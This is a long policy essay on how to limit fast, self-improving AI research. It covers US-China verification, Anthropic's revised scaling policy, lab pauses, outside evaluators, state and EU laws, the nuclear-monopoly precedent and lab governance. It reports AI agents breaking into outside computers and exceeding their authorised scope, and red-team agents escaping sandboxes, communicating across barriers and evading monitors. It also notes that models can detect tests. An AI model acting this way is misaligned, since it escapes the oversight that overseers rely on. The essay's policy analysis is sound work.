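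The military commitment goes further than the one Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which was only that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia* reported. But the new commitment would be very hard to check. Harack and colleagues consider rules for AI weapons among the hardest to verify, even after five years of work. A person could count as "involved" whether they studied a decision for an hour or approved a machine's recommendation within seconds.

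Neither government has announced limits on AI research, computing power or model capability, or a right to inspect the other's laboratories. The September and November agreements could reduce the risk of misunderstanding, but they would not prevent either country from racing.

After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed a lead over China of at least a year. He also said he did not want to open American AI to China while the United States was ahead. His position reflects the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, since the leader has more secrets that its rival could copy. The Straits Times reports that US officials usually put China only a few months behind, so it is unclear how large a lead Trump would be protecting.

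China may not accept inspectors, even though Xi has called for cooperation. It might benefit from an agreement that slowed the country leading in AI, but its government has more to hide from foreign inspectors. Suspicion has grown on both sides. In September, the United States accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training their own systems on the models' answers. China's embassy had called earlier accusations of this kind "baseless".

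New chip restrictions on 16 November added to the tension, and Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Such restrictions could still help prepare for verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes methods that governments could introduce in about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could help monitor a future agreement. But if the restrictions pushed China to rely on its own chips, American tracking would cover less of China's research.

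Better inspections would not be enough if the two governments did not want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes this point about arms control in general. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk, but that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

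Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Вести.ru's *США на саммите G20 будут продвигать темы экономического роста и безопасности* (2026) lists the planned topics as investment, energy, critical minerals and cooperation on technology. Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Washington wants to narrow the agenda to its economic priorities. Neither article on the agenda mentions limits on AI research.

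## Do pledges and laws hold when AI research speeds up?

Without an international agreement, the only limits on AI research are national laws and the limits companies set for themselves. Downs and his co-authors warned that states mostly sign treaties that require what they would have done anyway, and the same may be true of companies' promises. A promise is better evidence of restraint when a company has to give something up to keep it. Companies have accepted short pauses, but Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise before having to act on it. Laws are harder to withdraw, but they can take years to come into force, and most American ones require companies to disclose risks, not reduce them.

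### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that named dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the safeguards each would require. The company said it would pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

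Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Supporters of an American lead make the same argument about countries. Anthropic changed the policy because it expected this situation, which it acknowledged had not yet arisen.

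In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Governments had also acted slowly, and one company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards on its own. Anthropic cited a RAND finding that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

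The February policy still commits Anthropic to delay its work in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are all careful.** If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

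Neither commitment applies in a close race against careless rivals, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Even a clear lead might not last long enough. Suppose Anthropic was four months ahead and needed nine months to show that a model was safe. If its rivals kept working at the same speed, they would catch up after four months, with five months of safety work left, and the commitment would have ended before then.

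In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some of them now give no weight to any laboratory's safety promises.

Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to reach the same threshold. The pause was therefore always conditional, though many people thought it was binding and Anthropic did not correct them. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund prefer an honest, weaker promise to a strong one that Anthropic would not keep. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a pause would have alarmed the public in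 a way that a published report will not.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The reports must cover any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research, so they are useful for tracking recursive self-improvement. But the policy requires an outside reviewer only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic will mostly judge its own progress.

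Anthropic may soon have to make a difficult judgement about whether Claude has reached the threshold for automated research in its February policy. The policy set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. METR estimates that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled, which is close enough to the threshold for the exact wording to matter. The estimate does not show that Claude has reached the threshold, because METR used a later baseline and measured only well-defined tasks. Anthropic can also change the wording, and it had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

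### The pauses of August and September

Over the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computers during tests, and both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI described its August pause in a post called *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in a post on alignment and security. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

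| What the company stopped | Trigger | Length | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training of its latest models (August) | The summer's incidents | Two weeks, though its largest planned training run waited until 28 August | The dates come from OpenAI |
| Anthropic: outside cyber tests and riskier kinds of training (August) | The summer's incidents | Several weeks | The dates come from Anthropic |
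| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models (September) | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | 11 days | Outside evaluators found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems but had not verified the repairs |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI dropped the planned October release | The tests were internal |

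The August pause did not solve OpenAI's problem. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the research model reached the internet less than three weeks later.

The September pause is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement, because OpenAI stopped using its most capable models internally as well as training them. It spent the time testing its defences with teams of agents that tried to escape. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents could leave their restricted environments, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart. OpenAI says it did not find an easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and restarted on 1 October.

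OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That delay was twice as long as the pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's examples, pacing can often survive a delay of a few months before a rival notices cheating, so 22 days would be tolerable. But OpenAI chose the length of this delay, and a rival that had promised to stay paused for as long as OpenAI did would have had to trust the company to say when it restarted.

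METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, provided a partial check. On 22 October they published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards.

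None of this delayed OpenAI much. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, it grows by only about 6% in 11 days. The six-month pause that Aschenbrenner thought might be necessary would be about 16 times as long, and a pause would have to last at least 12 months to prove Dasdan wrong. OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to stop. It has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and few companies could let that continue.

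Still, OpenAI stopped without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This is some evidence that racing is not always in a company's interest, at least over a few days. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost the company more, because it gave up sales. But a company can still use an unreleased model for research, so cancelling a release does not necessarily slow recursive self-improvement.

### Amodei's essay and the outside evaluators

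Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, after some Anthropic researchers had left and warned about the technology's dangers. He wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, developers to coordinate their pace, and countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, who would have permanent access (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Employees also supported pacing in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", but it cannot bind their companies.

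Admitting the evaluators is the only part of the essay that Anthropic could carry out alone. It is also the easiest part, because it does not require the company to slow down. The company acted fairly quickly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR staff had begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

Six METR employees will see what Anthropic's own risk team sees, except for customer data, legal matters and model architecture, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR may publish its conclusions without permission, though Anthropic can remove information in a few categories defined in advance. The redactions to METR's review of the pace of Anthropic's research show why this limit on publication matters.

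Keeping the architecture secret could still be a problem. Some advances in AI research are changes to the architecture, so the evaluators might see that a new model was much better without being able to tell why. They also have no power to stop anything, so their work will restrain Anthropic only if customers, employees or governments react to what they report.

OpenAI has been slower. It was still finalising contracts with evaluators in October, according to a CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The company had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Employees who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less, whichever account is correct.

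It is also unclear who will pay for this work. Most evaluators are small nonprofits, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that they need a viable business model. An evaluator that depends on the company it examines has a reason to judge it leniently. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, but that doesn't settle who else would fund them.

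Amodei hopes that good practices will spread through competition. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that when people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few of them do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to race too.

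The record so far partly supports Amodei. Eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks, and OpenAI matched the promise on evaluators within days. But neither practice has required a company to give up much development time. The promise to pause might have done so, but Williams and Freund fear that other companies will now use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own.

### Laws and their starting dates

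A company can rewrite its own policy more easily than it can get a law repealed. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that neither law requires particular safeguards or provides a way to check that a company is following its own plan. Early drafts of both laws included audits, but legislators removed them.

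In February, within a day of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a safety group called The Midas Project claimed that the company had broken SB 53 and could owe millions of dollars. OpenAI's safety plan was ambiguous, as such plans often are, and no trusted body existed to decide what it required, so people argued about it online. Illinois has since passed a law that fills this gap with audits, but they do not begin until 2028.

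The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, test models, restrict them or withdraw them from the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. But the European rules mainly cover models that companies put on the market, and it is less clear how far they apply to a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

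The delay before a law takes effect matters more when AI research is fast. Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks AI can do doubles roughly every four months. The first audit year under Illinois's law begins at the start of 2028, about 18 months after the governor signed it. If the doubling rate holds, task length would rise about 23-fold in that time (4.5 doublings). An AI that could do a task that takes a person 16 hours at the signing could then do one that takes about nine working weeks. If the auditors reported at the end of 2028, task length would have risen about 180-fold since the signing.

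The same calculation can be made for the other measures:

| Measure | Starts | Delay after adoption | Rise in task length during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 3 months | 1.7-fold |
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | 24 months | 64-fold |
| White House accord (voluntary) | September 2026 | None | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 12 months | 8-fold |
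| Illinois's audits | 2028 | 18 months | 23-fold |

These figures assume that task length keeps doubling every four months, which may not happen. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the recent trend is uncertain. If the doubling time were seven months, task length would rise only sixfold before Illinois's first audit year. AI that can complete longer tasks is also not necessarily more dangerous. And a law can remain useful as AI improves, because an auditor can check whether a company follows its current safety plan even if the law's drafters did not foresee what that plan would say.

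The delay could still be very harmful if AI starts to speed up its own development. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, halfway through Illinois's first audit year. They also estimate that, if nothing else slowed progress, the pace might increase tenfold in the 18 months or so after full automation, and developers would then make a year's worth of today's progress in five weeks. A law passed at the start of this period, with the same delay as Illinois's, would begin at the end of it.

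The White House Accord on Super Intelligence avoided the delay by giving up legal force. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it with President Trump on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, a board committee, and an outside auditor or evaluator. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Its effect is hard to separate from what the companies had already planned. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, but more than two weeks before the signing, it and OpenAI had already promised to admit evaluators.

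### A fast restriction with few checks

A president can act much sooner when no new law is needed. In June 2026, the US government quickly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, but few people outside the executive branch had a chance to review the decision first.

The restriction limited who could use the models but not how fast Anthropic could build new ones, so it did little to slow recursive self-improvement. It could even have left the company with more computing power for research. It also showed foreign users how little control they have over systems that run in American data centres. This lack of control was one of the objections to letting the United States lead, even with its allies as partners.

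A limit on AI research set by executive action can start quickly, but it is a weak commitment because the next president can reverse it, as happened to the 2023 order on AI safety. China would have little reason to slow its own research in return. A law would be more convincing but would probably arrive later, so governments may have to choose between a limit that starts in time and one that lasts.

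### What governments could prepare

A government could avoid some of this delay by preparing its powers in advance and using them only when the evidence calls for it, as Chan and colleagues recommend. Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, so some of the people asking for oversight work at the companies that governments would oversee.

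They first want governments to learn what is happening inside those companies. Current reporting laws either do not adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or do not specify what the company must measure. Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, who supervises the systems, and what has gone wrong. Reports should also show how companies divide their spending between human researchers, experiments and AI workers, since economists need this to estimate whether progress could accelerate by itself. Governments could also require independent evaluators to test systems before a company uses them internally, or place evaluators inside the company permanently.

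Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find the same gap in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper. Frontier laboratories do not systematically report how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement comes from AI's ideas. Sarma and colleagues look for policies that would work well whether progress is fast or slow, and reporting is an obvious candidate.

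They also treat AI systems that do research as an existing security problem. These systems have the same access as a trusted employee to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who took control of one could subtly influence the AI systems the laboratory builds next. Protecting against this would be useful even if an intelligence explosion never happened.

Chan and colleagues go further and ask governments to develop ways to slow automated research. A government could limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period, or require a company to show that its monitoring works before it continues. It could also arrange with data centres to pause particular research jobs in an emergency. Some of the most dangerous work could be confined to computers with no outside connection. Between countries, they recommend sharing information about incidents, developing ways to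 verify a future agreement, and running war games.

A government that holds a power in reserve needs a clear trigger for using it, and Anthropic's experience suggests that such a trigger will be hard to design. The company set its own thresholds and had full access to its models, yet it still could not always tell whether a model had crossed one. A government would know less and would face lawyers who disputed the result. It could respond in several smaller steps instead of one large one, so that an uncertain result led to more inspection and only strong evidence led to a pause.

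Chan and colleagues worry that rapid AI progress could destroy the checks on whoever holds such powers. Courts, companies and rival states can restrain one another today because none is vastly more capable than the rest. Like their co-author Davidson, they fear that the automation of government and secret access to the best systems would make it easier to seize power.

Powers to slow AI research could make this worse. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favourite. If the government held four companies to half speed for a year and left a fifth alone, the fifth would gain a six-month lead. A court that took two years to hear the other companies' complaint could not undo that lead.

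They therefore want safeguards ready before the technology is. Other branches of government could have their own AI tools to check the executive, and official AI systems would have to follow the law. Citizens would have access to AI to help them detect and challenge unlawful uses of the technology. Courts would probably need a way to review, within days, an order to slow research. Accountable governments already have most of the institutions this would require, but those institutions would have to work much faster.

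### The case against acting too soon

Hyperdimensional accepts that automated research could lead to superintelligence within a couple of years, but opposes mandatory safety standards for now. Its author doubts that officials could write standards better than current practice, and thinks trying would probably make safety and security worse. Better AI will also change which safeguards are possible and worth having, so a rule written today could require the wrong ones.

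An article in the National Law Review points out that advanced models can sometimes detect a test and behave differently during it. A law that required one particular test might therefore favour a model that had learned to recognise it, while its developer spent time on compliance that it could have spent on better methods. Anthropic reached a related conclusion about its own policy, deciding that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid.

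The National Law Review article instead recommends that regulators forbid certain harmful outcomes, such as an AI system leaving its permitted environment or misleading its supervisors, and let each company decide how to prevent them. A named senior person would be responsible for each highly autonomous system, as supervisors at brokerage firms are for automated trading. These rules would stay relevant for longer than a technical standard and give someone a personal reason to be careful. They would be less useful against a catastrophe, because punishing the responsible person afterwards would not repair the damage.

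Hyperdimensional proposes private verification instead. Public companies have to publish their accounts, but investors trust those accounts because independent auditors check them. The essay roughly estimates that audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. Similar bodies could check whether AI developers follow their own safety plans, perhaps because an insurer demanded it. The essay acknowledges that industry could capture these bodies, that the checks could become a formality, and that high costs could keep new companies out. Its author advises organisations in this field and owns a small share of an AI insurance company, so he could benefit from the plan.

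Hyperdimensional and Chan and colleagues disagree less than they seem to. Both want outside experts to check what companies do, and both worry about regulators making things worse. They disagree about whether governments should also prepare to limit the research itself. The case for waiting is strongest for detailed technical standards, which could be wrong and hard to change. It is much weaker for reporting requirements, because officials cannot learn to write better rules without information that companies now keep private.

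Waiting also has risks. Hyperdimensional expected in early 2026 that independent verification would be ready within a year or two. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would rise eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two. A legislature can repeal a bad rule, even if companies that benefit from it may resist, but it could not go back and collect evidence about an intelligence explosion that had already happened.

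## Would those who gained control share it or give it up?

A project that won the race to advanced AI, or a government that held back everyone else's research, would hold power it had promised to share later. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win first and then share the benefits with China. Forethought's proposed consortium would negotiate a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI. Both plans depend on the holder keeping its promise, and people who want power divided from the start doubt that it would.

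Suppose two equal rivals race for a prize worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Sharing from the start would give each of them 60, because neither would waste money or take dangerous risks to win. Each can expect only 50 from racing, so both prefer to share. If one side becomes 70% sure of winning, it can expect 70 from racing and would refuse to share. After it has won, sharing would leave it with 40 less. Leaders whose motives never changed would therefore agree to share while the rivals were equal but refuse once their own side was well ahead.

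Supporters of winning first can reply that advanced AI might create so much wealth that the winner could give most of it away and hardly notice. That is a good reason to expect the winner to be generous with money and medicine. But giving others a veto would reduce the winner's control, however rich it was. After 1945, the United States had to decide whether to share its wealth and whether to share control.

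### The American nuclear monopoly

Only the United States had atomic bombs between July 1945 and August 1949. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, proposed a way for the country to give up its bombs. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs, and it would spread the plants among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once and would have plants of their own.

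President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the delegates, in a speech quoted by Williams (2005), that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He had added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The steps would come in this order:

1. Countries would sign a treaty and let the authority survey and take over their uranium.
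2. Inspectors would enter every country, including the Soviet Union, and the authority would take charge of all dangerous plants.
3. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over what it knew.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban the bomb and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out controls. Each side asked the other to make itself vulnerable first. In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes*, Signore Galilei (2026) calls the American offer to disarm eventually a "pinky promise".

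The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Boudreaux's conclusion that the Soviets saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. Even after the United States disarmed, its scientists would have known how to build a bomb, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop before they learned. Inspections would also have opened up a very secretive country. Most members of the United Nations sided with the United States, so without a veto the Soviet Union expected to lose important votes. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so he might have rejected a fairer offer too.

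American behaviour did little to reassure him. The United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll 17 days after Baruch's speech. In August 1946 Congress banned the sharing of nuclear secrets with any country, including Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Roosevelt had secretly promised Churchill in 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the war, but Congress did not know about the promise. Britain had to develop its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. An ally that joined an American AI project because of a private assurance would risk being shut out in the same way.

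The United States eventually shared the benefits of atomic energy. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered other countries help with civilian reactors, but the country kept its nuclear weapons.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from these years that radical plans for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". For example, a government can safely praise a plan it expects its rival to reject.

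Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. But the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. It had also cut its armed forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun Western Europe. American officials mostly expected the monopoly to last into the 1950s, so they saw no need to hurry, and many thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong.

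Those who trust democracies with a lead in AI can point out that the United States did not try to conquer the world when it was the only nuclear power. This is some evidence of restraint, but conquest would have required enormous losses of life and resources. It is weaker evidence of what a country would do if it could overpower its rivals with few losses.

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had dismantled its six bombs by 1991. By then the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the white minority government was preparing to lose power. The government gave up weapons that were becoming less valuable to it, much as the United States gave up votes in Intelsat when it expected its lead to shrink. Control of self-improving AI, by contrast, would probably be gaining value when the time came to share it.

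### What carries over to AI

The dispute over the order of steps would probably return. The United States would want to inspect Chinese data centres before sharing control of its best systems, and China would want some of that control before admitting inspectors. Boudreaux also argues that rivals cannot be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. A treaty that froze everyone at today's level of AI would lock in such an advantage.

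In other ways, the nuclear case is more reassuring than AI is likely to be. An atomic bomb does not help its owner design a better one, so the Soviet Union could refuse Baruch's terms and still catch up. If recursive self-improvement made a lead grow, a country that refused bad terms might never be offered better ones. A bomb is also mainly useful as a threat, while AI could run ministries, factories and police forces, so a government that gave it up would lose something it used every day.

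It would also be harder to prove that the leader had given anything up. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and watch workers take a bomb apart, but a developer that deleted a model in front of them might have kept another copy. Sharing control of the data centres would be more convincing than destroying a model, because a hidden copy is not much use without chips to run it.

Signore Galilei suggests that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be less feasible than targeted enforcement, such as the partial measures the International Atomic Energy Agency began to apply after 1957. Those measures slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but the existing nuclear powers kept theirs. A similar approach to AI might keep dangerous systems away from terrorists without restraining the leading developers.

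### Powers that outlast an emergency

A government could also take control of AI under a state of emergency, which lets a leader temporarily bypass some of the usual limits. Lührmann and Rooney's *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The revised edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), which became a journal article in 2021, explains that emergency powers let a leader weaken democratic institutions while seeming to respect the constitution.

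The 59% is a relative increase, so a democracy with a 5% chance of eroding in a normal year would have about an 8% chance in a year under emergency rule.

The finding does not prove that emergency powers cause the damage. Governments declare emergencies during wars, terrorist attacks and unrest, which can themselves harm democracy, and a leader who already wants to weaken the courts has a good reason to declare one. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness but may also make the patient worse. Turkish democracy had already been weakening for years when President Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016. He kept it in place for two years, during which he dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and won a referendum that greatly increased his powers.

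*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, tentatively concludes that terrorism is less likely to damage a democracy through emergency powers than through the growth of a repressive state apparatus or a populist style of politics. For AI, this suggests that the systems a government builds during an emergency may matter more than the declaration itself. A president could, for example, end the emergency on schedule but keep an automated surveillance network built during it.

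Emergency powers can also be hard to take back. In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall. Lührmann and Rooney wrote in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy* that American democracy was much more robust than Turkey's, but that the declaration carried real risks. Both houses of Congress voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed their resolution and they lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override him. The original 1976 law let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling removed that option.

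Some leaders give emergency powers back. The British government took sweeping powers in 1939, and Parliament postponed the general election until 1945. Winston Churchill lost that election and left office immediately. He commanded millions of troops, but they would not have helped him stay. If AI systems had run the army and the ministries, the country would have depended more on his willingness to leave.

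### Companies that promise to restrain themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave people with no shares in the business some power over it. OpenAI's public test of that arrangement had a discouraging result.

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. The directors chose their own successors, and investors could not remove them. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with them but gave few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many employees expected to make money from a planned share sale. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

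The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman but could not run the company without its staff and investors. A law firm later found that his conduct had not required his removal, so the employees may have corrected a mistake. Whether or not they did, they had a veto that appeared in no legal document. Automated research would weaken that veto. A board could then replace a chief executive more easily, or a chief executive who controlled the AI could more easily ignore the board.

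OpenAI later proposed a new structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The company could not go ahead if the attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and after nearly a year of negotiation it accepted a different plan in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns around a quarter of the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), and Microsoft owns 27% (Virginia Business). But only the Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors (Delaware News, 2025). Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says that the directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model.

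In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the critics' group Not For Private Gain called the final restructuring a "substantial improvement" on the first proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The group counts 20 concessions, which the two attorneys general could demand because OpenAI needed something from them. Now that the restructuring is complete, the attorneys general would probably have to go to court to enforce the terms.

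The Foundation's power also depends on who sits on its board. In October 2025 nearly all of its directors, including Altman, were also directors of the company, so if they had removed the company's board, most of them would have lost their own seats on it. And a power to stop releases does not clearly cover a model the company uses only for its own research.

Anthropic gave a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, the trust could elect one of the company's five directors, and that number was due to rise to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority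 of the board.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post by loops (2026), reported on 7 October that the trust could fill four of the seven seats but had left one vacant. The directors it had chosen therefore held three of the six occupied seats, short of a majority, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

Anthropic changed its structure again when it sold shares to the public in November. Anthropic's *S-1*, the document it filed for investors, says the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the remaining board seats. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Public investors therefore can't outvote the founders or the trust.

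| | Who can remove directors | Who can remove the chief executive | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, 2023** | The nonprofit's own board | The nonprofit's board | Yes. Employees and investors reversed the decision within five days |
| **OpenAI since 2025** | The Foundation | The company's board | No known case against management's wishes |
| **Anthropic since its share sale** | The trust for a majority of seats; mainly the founders for the rest | The board | The trust has appointed directors, but is not known to have removed one in a dispute |

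The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to persuade its directors to dismiss him or replace them with people who would. Anthropic's staff might then follow the founders, the same problem that defeated OpenAI's board.

It is also unclear how secure the trust is. An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it under terms that Anthropic had not published. loops found nothing in the company's pre-sale certificate of incorporation that would let shareholders do this without the trust's consent, and presumed that any such power was in the unpublished trust agreement. After reading the new filing, thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The same post says Anthropic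 told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement, so a trustee who wanted to slow that research would be opposing the company's central business plan.

Once most of Anthropic's founders have left, their special share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). An outsider would then need several years to replace the whole board through ordinary elections. This would help protect a good board from a hostile buyer, but it would also make a bad board harder to remove.

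Even if both structures work as designed, they share power among very few people and give neither the public nor foreign governments a vote. OpenAI's Foundation answers to two state officials on some matters, and Anthropic's trustees largely choose their own successors.

### Institutions that could last indefinitely

A ruler who refuses to share power eventually dies, and the successor may be more generous. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could remove this chance, because it would allow people to build institutions that pursue almost any set of goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

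The argument has three parts, the first of which is that digital information need not decay. Today's constitutions change partly because each generation reads them differently, but an institution could store the AI system that its founders had instructed and consult the original whenever a question came up. Keeping several copies would protect it against damage. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a year, and the institution repairs them all by majority vote. If failures are independent, the chance that most copies are corrupted in the same year is about 0.03% with three copies and about one in 80 million with nine.

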